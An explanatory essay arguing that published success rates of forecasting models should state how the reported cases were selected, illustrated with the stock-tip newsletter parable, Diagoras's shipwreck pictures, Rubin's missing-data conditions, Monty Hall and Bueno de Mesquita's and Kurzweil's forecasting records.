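# Why claims about the reliability of prediction models should state how the reported sample was selected

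## What a claim of reliability rests on

People who publish a forecasting method usually publish its track record too. An election analyst counts the races that went as forecast, a fund manager reports ten years of returns, and a psychologist lists the experiments that came out as a theory predicted. Readers then take the past success rate as a guide to the next forecast, but how well it serves as one depends on how the cases were chosen. If failures were less likely than successes to be included, the rate will be too high even if every case is genuine. Statisticians call the general problem selection bias. Survivorship bias is the form in which failures, such as closed funds and bankrupt firms, are missing from the sample altogether. One modest remedy is for authors to state, next to any success rate, how they picked the cases.

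A prediction model is any fixed procedure that produces forecasts, such as a statistical formula, a theory with a rule for applying it, or a pundit's settled way of judging cases. A reliability claim is a published statement of how often or how well the model's forecasts come out right. For example, promoters of one political forecasting model have advertised that it is right nine times out of ten. The reported sample is the set of forecasts, cases or results on which the claim rests. The full record is every forecast, case or attempt that the claim could have covered, whether or not anyone reported it. The selection rule is the rule that led from the full record to the reported sample, or the habit that did so, since many authors never decide on a rule. It might be to include every forecast published in the past year, or only the forecasts the author remembers.

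If the author made ten forecasts and reports all ten, nine out of ten is the success rate for all the forecasts, which is what most readers take it to mean. If the author made forty and reports ten, readers can't tell from those ten how many of the forty were right. The total could be anywhere from nine, if all the unreported forecasts were wrong, to thirty-nine, if all of them were right.

A hit rate, such as nine out of ten, is the number of correct forecasts divided by the number of forecasts counted. It means little without the base rate, which is how often the event happens anyway. In a town where nine days out of ten are dry, a person who forecasts "dry" every morning is right nine times out of ten without knowing anything about the weather. Researchers therefore test whether a model beats luck or a trivial rule. Every such test has a false-positive rate, which is the share of worthless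 models that it passes by mistake. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) uses a rate of 5 per cent as its example. At that rate, a researcher who tries 20 worthless models should expect one to pass.

Investment strategies seldom yield a simple list of hits and misses, so analysts rely on the backtest, a simulation of what a strategy would have earned on past prices. They often score it by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 1 per cent a month on average, with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, has a monthly ratio of 0.25. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives the annual figure, about 0.87. Results are in-sample if they come from the data used to design the strategy,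 and out-of-sample if those data played no part in the design. A claim of being "right nine times out of ten" could describe either kind of result. The difference is large because it is fairly easy to tune a strategy until it fits prices one already has.

### The stock-tip letters

A reported sample can be no guide to the full record, as in an old story about a dishonest newsletter. The publisher picks a share and writes to 1,024 strangers, telling half of them that it will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 people who received the correct forecast, and again tells half of them that the share will rise and half that it will fall. He halves the list this way every week until, in the tenth, he writes to two people. One of them has then received ten correct forecasts in a row, and the publisher charges that person for the eleventh.

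The publisher has sent 2,046 letters, of which 1,023 were right, a hit rate of 50 per cent. The rate would have been the same whatever the market did, because each week he sent equal numbers of letters predicting each outcome. The last recipient's reported sample is ten letters, all of them right. The publisher wrote again only to people whose previous letter had been right, and he did not mention this selection rule in any of the letters.

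A guesser who makes a single run of ten calls has one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right, and that recipient may judge the publisher by those odds. But the publisher wrote to enough people to cover every possible sequence of ups and downs, so one perfect run was certain. If he had kept writing to all 1,024 people for the full ten weeks, giving each a different sequence, ten of them would have seen exactly nine correct calls.

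A commenter in the forum thread *Is this famous investment scam real or fiction?* (2012) traces the story back at least to "The Mail Order Prophet", a 1957 episode of *Alfred Hitchcock Presents*. Bailey and colleagues generalise it by noting that to end with *x* people who have each seen *n* correct forecasts, you start with 2<sup>*n*</sup> times *x* people. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg calls it the parable of the Baltimore stockbroker. In *Betting On Math*, an extract from his book *How Not to Be Wrong*, he reports that he could find no evidence of anyone ever running it on investors. The nearest thing he found was a 2008 television programme in which the British magician Derren Brown mailed horse-racing tips to thousands of people and ended with one person who believed Brown had a foolproof system.

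It is probably best to treat the letters as a thought experiment, but the same result can arise without fraud. *A Stock-Newsletter Scam* (2015), a reposted passage by the writer of the book *Innumeracy*, describes a publisher who starts with 64,000 letters and charges the last 1,000 recipients 1,000 dollars each. It then suggests that earnest but ignorant publishers may do much the same thing without knowing it. If 1,024 sincere newsletter writers with no skill each make ten independent calls, on average one of them will get all ten right. That writer will advertise the record in good faith, many of the others will give up, and a new subscriber will see an unbroken run of correct calls, as the victim of the fraud did.

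Readers can protect themselves up to a point without knowing the selection rule. Bailey and colleagues suggest demanding a run of successes so long that manufacturing it would be unprofitable. A run of twenty takes more than a million first-round letters for every recipient left at the end. They add that a run long enough to defeat a manager with no skill may not defeat a mediocre one who uses the letters to inflate a small real ability. Their version of the scheme also uses e-mail, so a million letters cost very little.

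### Diagoras and the pictures of the saved

Probably the oldest surviving statement of the problem is in Cicero's *On The Nature Of The Gods*, a dialogue that *Egyptians* (Harland, 2023) dates to about 45 BCE. Near the end of the third book, the Roman priest Cotta attacks the Stoic doctrine that the gods look after human beings. He concedes that good people sometimes prosper, but says this is no reason to credit the gods. He then tells a story about Diagoras, a Greek poet of the fifth century BCE with a reputation as an atheist. On Samothrace, a friend showed Diagoras pictures dedicated by sailors who had survived dangerous storms, and asked how he could deny providence when prayer had saved so many. Diagoras said that he could see the ones who were saved, "but where are those painted who were shipwrecked?"

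The friend's prediction model is that people who pray in a storm will reach harbour. His reported sample is the pictures dedicated by sailors who prayed and survived, while the full record would include everyone who ever prayed in a storm. Only survivors could dedicate a picture, so the sample leaves out everyone who prayed and drowned, even though no sailor lied and nobody removed any pictures. The hit rate among the pictures is 100 per cent, and it would still be 100 per cent if prayer had no effect or did harm.

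Cotta then tells a second story. Diagoras was at sea in a storm, and the frightened sailors told him that they deserved it for letting him aboard. He pointed to other ships in the same trouble and asked whether they thought Diagoras was on those as well. The sailors lacked a base rate, because they had considered only their own ship, which carried an atheist, and not the ships in the storm that didn't. The friend on Samothrace needed a similar comparison. Even with a complete list of the sailors who prayed, including those who drowned, he could not have judged whether prayer helped without knowing the survival rate of sailors who did not pray.

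### Chance, fabrication and leaked answers

A reliability figure of nine out of ten can mislead for reasons unrelated to how the author chose the cases. Stating the selection rule does not fix those problems, so they are best treated separately.

A model's reported hit rate can differ from its true rate by chance, especially in a small sample. Suppose a model's true hit rate is 70 per cent and its author reports all ten forecasts she has made. She will get nine or more hits about 15 per cent of the time. With a hundred forecasts, she would get ninety or more less than twice in a million. Chance error in the Sharpe ratio also shrinks with more data. By the formula that Bailey and colleagues use, the measured annual ratio of a strategy whose true ratio is zero has a standard deviation of about 1 after one year of data and about 0.5 after four.

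A larger sample reduces chance error but does not correct a selection rule that favours successes. Suppose a model does no better than a coin flip, and an author reports every hit but only one in nine misses. From 900 forecasts, she will publish about 450 hits and 50 misses, an apparent accuracy of 90%. From 9,000, she will publish about 4,500 hits and 500 misses. The apparent accuracy is still 90%, but the larger sample makes it look more trustworthy.

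Fabrication is easier to catch, at least in principle. If an author has invented cases, an auditor who checks each one against outside records should eventually find one that never happened. The same auditor could check all ten of the last recipient's letters against the share's price history and find nothing wrong. Ellenberg points out that the stockbroker misleads his victim with a true statement from which the victim draws the wrong conclusion. To expose him, the auditor would need the letters he sent to other people.

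Leakage occurs when the answers to a test reach the model, or the person designing it, before the test. Bailey and colleagues describe a researcher who sets a trading system's parameters to remove particular recommendations that she knows lost money. Even if she publishes the whole backtest, the figure will be too high. Holding back part of the data for a final check is not very convincing either if she had access to all of it from the start. Bailey and colleagues single out one good exception, in which Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on prices that did not yet exist. This rules out leakage but not selection, since a less scrupulous team could present ten strategies at ten conferences and later mention only the one that worked.

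### Harmless and harmful selection

Evaluators can rarely report every case, but some ways of selecting cases do not change measured accuracy. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tests this by simulation. The simulated model had a true accuracy of 75 per cent, but the evaluator could see the correct answers for only some cases. When those cases were chosen at random, measured performance matched true performance, apart from the extra noise of a smaller sample. When they were mostly easy cases, the model appeared to perform better than it did, though reweighting them recovered the true figures. When they were selected by their correct answers, so that they included too many positives or too many negatives, accuracy did not change but other measures did, including the share of positive predictions that were correct.

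*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) gives an exact way to break down the difference between a model's average error on selected cases and its average error on all cases. Once the cases are sorted into groups, the difference is the sum of two terms, one for the changed mix of groups and one for changes within the groups. Hit rates can be broken down in the same way. Suppose half the cases in a full record are easy and the model is right on 95 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and it is right on 55 per cent. Its overall hit rate is 75 per cent. If an author reports seven easy cases for every hard one, chosen at random within each group, the hit rate rises to 90 per cent, and the changed mix accounts for all 15 extra points. An author who keeps the mix even but drops enough misses can also reach 90 per cent, and then the extra points come from within the groups. A reader who can tell easy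 cases from hard ones and knows how common each kind is can correct for the changed mix, but that information doesn't reveal the dropped misses.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) models drug discovery as a chain of stages at which developers discard candidate molecules based on early assay results, structural warnings and expert judgment. If nobody recorded why certain molecules advanced, the surviving archive may not hold enough information to reconstruct what happened to the rest. Selection effects also occur outside simulations and formal models. According to *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (2021), the selection of cases in the Kemmeren data set was probably a key driver of the predictive performance reported for several new causal models.

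Some selection rules don't distort a model's reported accuracy, but others can make a model that guesses at random appear to be right nine times out of ten. When does a reader need to know which rule the author used?

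## When the way the cases were chosen changes what they show

Readers need to know the selection rule when it was related to whether the forecasts were right. An unrelated rule does not bias the hit rate. Suppose a model has made 400 forecasts, of which 240, or 60 per cent, were right. If its author reports 100 of them drawn at random, the expected hit rate is still 60 per cent, and about 95 draws in 100 will give a rate between 52 and 68 per cent. Reporting only the forecasts made on even dates causes no bias either, as long as even dates are as easy to forecast as odd ones.

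An author may also choose cases by a feature that is visible before the result is known, such as the difficulty of the question. This changes the mix of cases and so the hit rate, but a reader can correct for it if the author publishes a separate rate for each kind. A model that is right on 95 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones scores 90.5 per cent on a set of 90 easy and 10 hard questions, but 72.5 per cent on an even mix. Someone who expects three in ten questions to be hard can calculate 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 and expect the model to be right 81.5 per cent of the time. A reader who has only the overall rate, with no information about the mix, cannot make this calculation.

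A reader can adjust for the mix of cases only when the author has named every feature that both guided the choice and bears on the result. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, works out this limit for medical models. For example, one equation predicts kidney failure from a patient's age, sex and kidney filtration rate, and a fuller version adds the level of albumin, a protein, in the urine. Doctors test for albumin less consistently, often only when something worries them, and the fuller version can be used only for patients who have had the test. If doctors order the test based only on age, sex and filtration rate, the tested patients may be much sicker than the rest, but patients who match on those three things face the same risk whether or not they were tested. If doctors also respond to symptoms that the equation leaves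 out, this no longer holds.

### Choosing by the result

Now suppose the author looks at the results before deciding what to report. Say the model makes *N* forecasts with a true accuracy of *a*, so that *aN* of them are right and (1 − *a*)*N* are wrong. The author reports a share *s* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures. The reported sample then holds *asN* successes and (1 − *a*)*fN* failures. Dividing the successes by the total makes *N* cancel:

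reported rate = *as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

In the record of 400 forecasts, this author has 240 hits (*a* = 0.6). She reports 216 of them (*s* = 0.9) and 48 of her 160 misses (*f* = 0.3). Her reported rate is therefore 216 out of 264, or 82 per cent, even though every result she reports is true and 48 of them are misses.

The relation is simpler in odds, meaning successes per failure. The reported odds are the true odds multiplied by *s*/*f*. Here the true odds are 1.5 to 1 and the author is three times as likely to report a success as a failure, so the reported odds are 4.5 to 1, which is 82 per cent again. Only the ratio matters. An author who reports 9 per cent of her successes and 3 per cent of her failures will also show 82 per cent, and one who reports both at the same rate will show the true figure however few cases she publishes. Running the sum backwards gives the true accuracy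 behind a reported 90 per cent:

| Times likelier the author was to report a success than a failure | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 31% |

Few readers will know that ratio, and authors may not know it either, but authors can more easily say how many forecasts they made. Suppose an author reports 100 cases with 90 hits and adds that the full record has 400. The true rate could be anywhere from 22.5 per cent, if all 300 unreported forecasts were misses, to 97.5 per cent, if all were hits. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of the record left out, here 75 per cent. If the full record had 110 forecasts instead, the bounds would be about 82 and 91 per cent.

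These bounds hold regardless of why cases are missing, but they are often wide. For the author who published 264 forecasts out of 400, they run from 54 to 88 per cent. Both the true rate of 60 per cent and the reported 82 per cent fall within them, so a reader can't tell from the bounds alone that the reported rate is too high. A reader learns a lot from the size of the record when the author has reported nearly all of it, but very little when she has reported a small part.

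### Rubin's conditions for ignoring what is missing

Statisticians meet the same problem whenever a data set has gaps. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Donald Rubin (1976) set out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps and analyse the remaining data as they stand. The main condition is that the data are "missing at random", meaning that, given the observed data, the chance of this particular pattern of gaps doesn't depend on the missing values. The name misleads many people, because the gaps don't have to occur purely by chance.

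A stricter condition is "missing completely at random", under which every case has the same chance of going missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that ran out of batteries. To extend the example, suppose a scale often fails on soft floors and its owner records the floor for every object. The missing weights are not missing completely at random, but they are missing at random as long as heavy and light objects on any given floor are equally likely to go unweighed. If a scale jams under heavy loads, the data meet neither condition, because whether a weight is missing depends on the weight itself.

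In symbols, let *Y*<sub>obs</sub> stand for the values the analyst has, *Y*<sub>mis</sub> for the values she lacks, and *M* for the pattern of gaps. Let θ be the quantity she wants to estimate and φ whatever governs the gaps. Data are missing at random if, for the pattern and values she actually has and for every possible value of *Y*<sub>mis</sub>,

P(*M* | *Y*<sub>obs</sub>, *Y*<sub>mis</sub>, φ) = P(*M* | *Y*<sub>obs</sub>, φ)

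The probability of everything she sees, gaps included, then splits into two factors:

P(*Y*<sub>obs</sub>, *M* | θ, φ) = P(*M* | *Y*<sub>obs</sub>, φ) × P(*Y*<sub>obs</sub> | θ)

The first factor doesn't contain θ, so it can't favour one value of θ over another, and she can drop it. Rubin also requires θ and φ to be "distinct", which roughly means that learning one would reveal nothing about the other. These two conditions are enough for Bayesian inference and for any method that relies only on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of θ. For methods based on how often a result would occur in repeated samples, such as significance tests, Rubin adds a third condition, that the data be "observed at random", meaning that the pattern of gaps doesn't depend on the observed values either. *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021), a later review, covers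 criticisms of these definitions and argues that weaker conditions are enough for one common sampling-based method.

An author who chooses at random which forecasts to report meets the condition. So does one who chooses them by difficulty, provided she states the difficulty of every forecast in the full record. A reader still can't take her 90.5 per cent as the accuracy of the full record, but he can apply the separate rates for easy and hard questions in the reported cases to the unreported ones. An author who drops misses fails the condition, as the jamming scale does, because the forecasts are left out for having missed. Distinctness can also fail. If authors with good models publish more of their forecasts, the amount an author publishes is evidence of the model's accuracy, and a reader who ignores the unreported forecasts loses that evidence.

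### Monty Hall and the three prisoners

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one room holds 100,000 dollars and the others are empty. She picks door 1. The host opens door 2, shows an empty room and offers her door 3 instead. She could see the same empty room under several rules for opening doors, and nobody has stated which one the host follows. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) points out that the right choice depends on the rule. If he always opens an empty door that she did not pick, door 3 has the money two times in three and she should switch. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to have the money. If he opens a door only when her first pick was right, she should stay with door 1.

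The statistician Glenn Shafer works through an older version with numbers in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*. Art, Bob and Carl are in prison, and Art knows that one of them will be executed, each with probability one-third. The guard is not allowed to tell Art his fate but agrees to name one other prisoner who will go free, and he names Carl. If Art simply strikes Carl off the list, his chance of execution rises from one-third to one-half. It would have risen just as much if the guard had named Bob, so Art could apparently worsen his prospects merely by asking.

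Art's mistake was to condition on the fact that Carl will go free. He had learned something narrower, that the guard, under those rules, chose to name Carl. If Bob is the condemned man, the guard has to name Carl. If Art is, the guard has a choice and names Carl with some probability *q*. Art's chance of execution is then *q*/(1 + *q*). If the guard picks fairly, *q* is ½ and Art's chance is one-third, so he has learned nothing about himself. If the guard names Carl whenever he can, *q* is 1 and Art's chance is one-half. If the guard avoids naming Carl whenever he can, *q* is 0 and Art is safe. Shafer notes that Art may have no idea how the guard chooses, in which case he has no good way to calculate his chance.

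Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, restates a general point from his 1985 article, that revising a probability after learning something is legitimate only if a protocol, a rule fixed in advance for what one might learn and when, included that information among the possibilities. He pictures a series of yes-or-no observations as a branching tree. Three coin flips allow 8 sequences and 256 events, but someone who learns the flips in order can be in only 15 positions, seven before the last flip and eight after it. None of the other events will ever be exactly what she has learned so far. A claim such as "these nine forecasts came true" usually describes an event of that other kind. It doesn't correspond to any point in the history of the forecasts as they happened, so the reader needs a protocol for what the author reports as well as for the events.

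Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief to revise as evidence arrives, often reply that one should condition on everything, including the fact of having learned it. Shafer agrees, but says that this answer assumes a protocol without making clear how demanding that assumption is. Following it requires a probability model of one's whole learning process, which people often can't supply. In his earlier article, he allows that a Bayesian argument without a protocol can still persuade if neither the analyst nor whoever supplied the information had a systematic bias in choosing it, a condition that authors promoting their own models are unlikely to meet.

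### Filtered evidence

Yudkowsky's essay also includes a coin example closer to a forecasting record. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips.

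*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) gives an example in which a speaker announces that flips four, six and nine out of ten landed heads. Each head is twice as likely from a heads-favouring coin as from a tails-favouring one. If the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, the odds that the coin favours heads are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. If the speaker reports all the heads and nothing else, the same announcement implies that the other seven flips were tails, and the odds become 8 to 128, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06.

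Davis argues that a listener who knows the speaker's rule for choosing what to report is never misled in this example, but one who is wrong about the rule can be led to almost any conclusion. A coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time still yields about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, enough for a speaker whom listeners wrongly trust to convince them that it favours tails. Hearing from more speakers helps only if their omissions differ. Davis imagines a town where people lose friends and promotions if they report more than one fact that favours the rival party for every three that favour their own. Everyone there tells the truth but leaves out the same kind of facts. Davis's partial remedy is for speakers to tell listeners what they filter out, on the principle that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". Davis warns readers to be sceptical of the town's relevance to real life, but the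 coin arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

Readers can also learn from what a source leaves out. In Yudkowsky's essay, a clever arguer paid to sell a box tries to persuade a buyer that it contains a diamond, using only true statements. In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky says that the buyer's confidence should rise with each point and then drop sharply when the arguer finishes, because the buyer then knows that no more points are coming. Likewise, if a promoter is sure to mention every success, the successes he lists are all he had, and the reader should compare that number with the number of forecasts he made.

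Yudkowsky also warns against using the filter as an excuse to dismiss evidence one dislikes. Facts chosen to support one side can still be true. In the example of 400 forecasts, the 90 reported hits happened, and they raise the lowest possible accuracy from zero to 22.5 per cent.

### Why a Bayesian still has to ask

There is a respectable argument that an experimenter's private intentions should not affect what the data show. Suppose a forecaster has nine hits and three misses. She may have planned to make twelve forecasts, or to stop at her third miss, which happened to be the twelfth forecast. Someone guessing by coin flip would get nine or more right out of twelve about 7.3 per cent of the time, but would take at least twelve forecasts to reach a third miss only about 3.3 per cent of the time. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a conventional significance test would therefore count the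 same results as significant only if she had planned to stop at her third miss.

Under either plan, though, a model with accuracy *a* produces that exact sequence of hits and misses with probability *a*<sup>9</sup>(1 − *a*)<sup>3</sup>. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence in the data about *a* depends only on how this probability changes with *a*, so the forecaster's plan is irrelevant. Most Bayesians accept this conclusion.

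The argument does not show that an author's reasons for reporting these twelve forecasts, and not others, are irrelevant, even if those reasons are just as private. The likelihood principle concerns the probability of the data that the reader actually receives, and a reporting rule changes that probability. In the coin example, suppose the coin favours heads. A speaker who would have reported the same three flips however they landed makes her announcement with probability (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, while one who reports all the heads and only the heads makes it with probability (2/3)<sup>3</sup>(1/3)<sup>7</sup>. The likelihood principle therefore requires the reader to ask about the rule.

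Rubin's conditions explain why stopping early differs from leaving out misses. If a forecaster stops at her third miss and reports the results that made her stop, the gap in her record depends only on data the reader has, whereas leaving out misses creates a gap that depends on data the reader lacks. The reader may not be able to tell the two apart. A forecaster who starts afresh after each bad run and publishes only the last one can truthfully say that she stopped when she chose to, but her unpublished earlier runs are still missing data.

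A harder case for Bayesians comes from a 1994 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. Suppose a laboratory tests ten drugs and a researcher studies the one with the highest measured effect. Conventional statistical methods require a correction, because that drug's result is probably due in part to luck. Senn (2008) reports in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* that Dawid observed that a Bayesian who studies this drug reaches the same conclusion about it as one who chose it before the test. The Bayesian calculation already uses all the data, so it needs no further correction for the selection.

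In Senn's version of the example, the drugs' true effects follow a bell-shaped prior distribution. When the measurement noise has four times the variance of that prior, the Bayesian estimate is one-fifth of the measured effect. A drug that measures 3 gets an estimate of 0.6, whether it was the only one tested or the best of ten. Senn checked this by simulation, using a randomly drawn drug in 500 runs and the best of ten in another 500. The slope linking true to measured effects was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. Luck had inflated the winners' measured effects considerably, but the shrinkage to one-fifth already corrected for that.

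Senn explains that someone who commits to such a prior claims to know the whole population of drugs, as if she had already seen the true effects of thousands, so nine more measurements add next to nothing. If she is less sure and treats the ten as members of one chemical family whose average effect she doesn't know, the other results start to matter. In one of Senn's examples, the best drug measures 3 and the others average 1. The simple prior gives the best drug an estimate of 2. If all the drugs in the family have the same true effect, Senn's formula gives about 1.27 when there are five drugs and about 1.01 when there are a hundred. Under some other assumptions about the family, the estimate rises above 2. Senn calls this dependence on the prior disturbing. In a remark below Senn (2013), *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Dawid says that choosing what to estimate after seeing the data can greatly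 increase the influence of the prior, and that an uncritical choice may produce conclusions "you simply should not believe".

In the 2013 article, Senn also considers a researcher who measures one drug 200 times, splits the measurements at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the group with the highest average. Senn says that a Bayesian must allow for this selection. The ten groups share a single true effect, and the highest of the ten group means will on average exceed it by about 1.5 standard errors.

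Every forecast in a prediction model's track record depends on the same unknown accuracy. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and 100 of its forecasts are divided into ten blocks of ten, any given block has less than a 5 per cent chance of containing nine or more correct forecasts, but the chance that at least one block does is about 38 per cent. A reader who sees only such a block has to allow for the other ninety forecasts, whichever school of statistics they follow.

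## Forecasters' records: which predictions were counted

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built the political model that promoters advertise as right nine times out of ten. It uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An analyst places every person or group with a stake in a decision on a numerical scale of possible outcomes, then rates how much influence each has and how much each cares about the issue. The ratings usually come from experts on the country or the problem. A program then simulates rounds of bargaining and forecasts where on the scale the parties will settle.

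The 90 per cent figure comes from Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as an analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. In an article on the Hoover Institution's website, he recalls testing the model on "scores of issues" before the events happened and finding it accurate 90 per cent of the time. Others then repeated the figure with few details. The NYU Alumni Magazine attributed it to a declassified CIA audit, and the speaker introducing the Carnegie Council's book talk *The Predictioneers Game* cited it as a reason not to be sceptical.

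The Hoover article also reports that a study of 21 European Community decisions put the probability that the predicted outcome occurred at 97 per cent. That figure can't be a plain hit rate, because 20 hits out of 21 would be 95 per cent and all 21 would be 100.

### What counted as a hit

*Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) gives a fuller account of what Feder reported in 1995. Feder called a forecast "on target" if it pointed in the right direction and a "bull's eye" if it was exactly right. The model and the experts who had supplied its inputs were both on target about 90 per cent of the time, but the model hit the bull's eye about 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as the experts.

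Promoters advertise how often the model's predictions were on target, although the experts did equally well on that measure. The bull's-eye comparison is much stronger evidence for the model, but "right six times out of ten" sounds less impressive. Feder also found that when the model and the experts disagreed, the model proved right. Most of those disagreements must have been about precision, because the model would have been on target more often than the experts if it had often been right about the direction when they were wrong.

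Bueno de Mesquita does not explain who chose the issues in Feder's test, exactly how many there were, or how close a forecast had to be to count as on target. He also does not compare them with everything the CIA ran through the model. In an interview quoted in the forum thread *The New Nostradamus*, he says Feder used the model more than a thousand times at the agency. Many of those uses may have been repeat runs on the same issue. But if there were 1,000 separate forecasts and Feder scored 80 of them, with 72 on target, the rate for the full record could be anywhere from 7 to 99 per cent. Nobody has shown that Feder left out failures. If he scored every issue the agency had finished with, or a random selection, the 90 per cent figure would stand.

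### Tetlock's and Green's objections

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades scoring experts' political predictions and found that many did no better than random guessing. In *Reading tarot on K Street*, a 2009 review of three books including Bueno de Mesquita's *The Predictioneer's Game*, he observes that luck alone will make a few pundits look like superstars. He calls Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive and praises him for keeping score, which few social scientists do. But he also raises the base-rate problem, since a meteorologist who predicts no rain in Phoenix will usually be right, and he adds that someone who always predicts war will never miss one.

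Tetlock also asks whether the model predicts better than an average of expert forecasts. Individual experts are easy to beat, and the average of several experts' forecasts often beats most of them. Since the model takes its inputs from experts, the natural comparison is with the average of those same experts' forecasts, which a table of how often each expert hit the bull's eye doesn't show. Bueno de Mesquita accepts this as the telling challenge.

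Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, had already used Feder's results against the model. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Green argued in 2002 that the model should be judged by whether it beats the experts, and concluded that the two did equally well. Bueno de Mesquita complains that Green reported the tie at 90 per cent but not the bull's-eye figures. If so, Green omitted the comparison the model won, and the model's promoters omit the tie.

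Green had also run an experiment, reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), in which he gave disguised accounts of six real conflicts to 21 game theorists. They picked the correct outcome in 37 per cent of their forecasts, compared with 28 per cent for students using their own judgement and 64 per cent for students who acted out the conflicts in role-play. Bueno de Mesquita's model was not tested, so the experiment provides little evidence about its accuracy. But commentators raised a similar objection about the choice of cases, suggesting that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better than the six Green had picked.

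He responded by adding three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had chosen for their own published forecasts. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports that the game theorists were more accurate on the new conflicts, at 39 per cent, than on five of the old ones, at 26 per cent. Their accuracy ranged from zero on a corporate takeover to 75 per cent on a dispute over river water, so an author who chose a single conflict could have reported either figure. Over all eight conflicts, game theorists and students using unaided judgement were each right 31 per cent of the time. Role-players were right 62 per cent of the time and were more accurate than the game theorists on every conflict.

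### Bueno de Mesquita's reply

To answer the point about Phoenix, Bueno de Mesquita lists 18 questions put to his model, taken from Feder and from a 1996 article by James Ray and Bruce Russett. They include who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed, and what the Philippines would do about American military bases. Few people would call these easy, so the list partly meets Tetlock's objection. But it doesn't include the model's answers or show which were correct, and he calls it a sample without explaining how it was selected. Readers can't check the timing either, because the CIA has declassified the questions but not the years it asked them.

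Bueno de Mesquita has better evidence than the classified record. He points to hundreds of forecasts that he and others published, or had accepted for publication, in peer-reviewed journals and books before the outcomes were known. These forecasts could not have been chosen for publication by how they turned out. He could still quote only the successes afterwards, but anyone could check by collecting all the forecasts and scoring each one. He names thirteen publications as examples and invites readers to look, but gives no overall count of hits and misses.

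Bueno de Mesquita also tests a newer version of the model against simple rules. One test starts from 1980 data on about 100 countries and forecasts how democratic each will be in every year to 2008. Through the 1980s, assuming no change gave a smaller average error than the model, 8 per cent against 16. In the 1990s the model did better, 20 per cent against 26, and after 2000 its lead grew to ten points. The test provides the comparison with "more of the same" that Tetlock demanded, but Bueno de Mesquita ran it when the outcomes were already known, and his only stated safeguard against hindsight is that the inputs date from 1980.

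The most useful test here uses European Union decisions. The political scientist Christopher Achen had found that a weighted average of the member states' starting positions predicted them about as well as any elaborate model. Bueno de Mesquita argues that his model suits hard bargaining, not the EU's routine cooperation. He therefore set aside 125 of the 162 issues in an existing data set because the members already had an agreed policy to fall back on, which left 37. He also had nine issues from another set with expert estimates of each party's flexibility, an input the newer model needs. He reports the average error on all three sets.

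| Issues tested | Average error, Bueno de Mesquita's model | Average error, weighted average of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with flexibility estimates | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| 37 without an earlier agreed policy | 16.9% | 19.4% |
| All 162 | 22.8% | 22.5% |

The model's lead disappears on the full set. The model may suit hard bargaining better, as he argues, but missing data could also explain the result. He had no flexibility estimates for the larger sets, so he gave every party a middling value of 50. When he did the same for the nine issues, the error rose from 8.9 to 21.9 per cent, much higher than the simple average's error. Readers can weigh these explanations because he states his rule for leaving issues out and prints the results with and without them. If he had published only the first row, the model would have looked clearly better than averaging.

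The CIA figure, by contrast, comes without the number of forecasts it covers. Stephen Walt, another scholar of international relations, complained that outsiders could not tell whether Bueno de Mesquita was right nine times in ten, nine in a hundred or nine in a thousand. Secrecy may be a good reason to withhold the forecasts, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold how many there were.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

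Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, published his predictions in books, so disagreement about his record comes from how people divide up and grade the same text. He has credited himself with 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94 per cent) and with 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). The 127 include 12 that he reportedly missed by only a year or two.

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports how volunteers marked 172 statements taken from the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They used a five-point scale from true to false. Of their marks, 42 per cent were true or weakly true, 46 per cent were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided.

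In a companion post with the same main title, Armstrong explains that he gave each of nine volunteers all 172 statements in a different random order and asked them to work down the list. Together they gave 531 marks, with one volunteer grading every statement and another only ten. If the volunteers had chosen which statements to grade, those who did only a few might have picked the most memorable successes or the silliest failures. With random orders, stopping early should not have favoured either.

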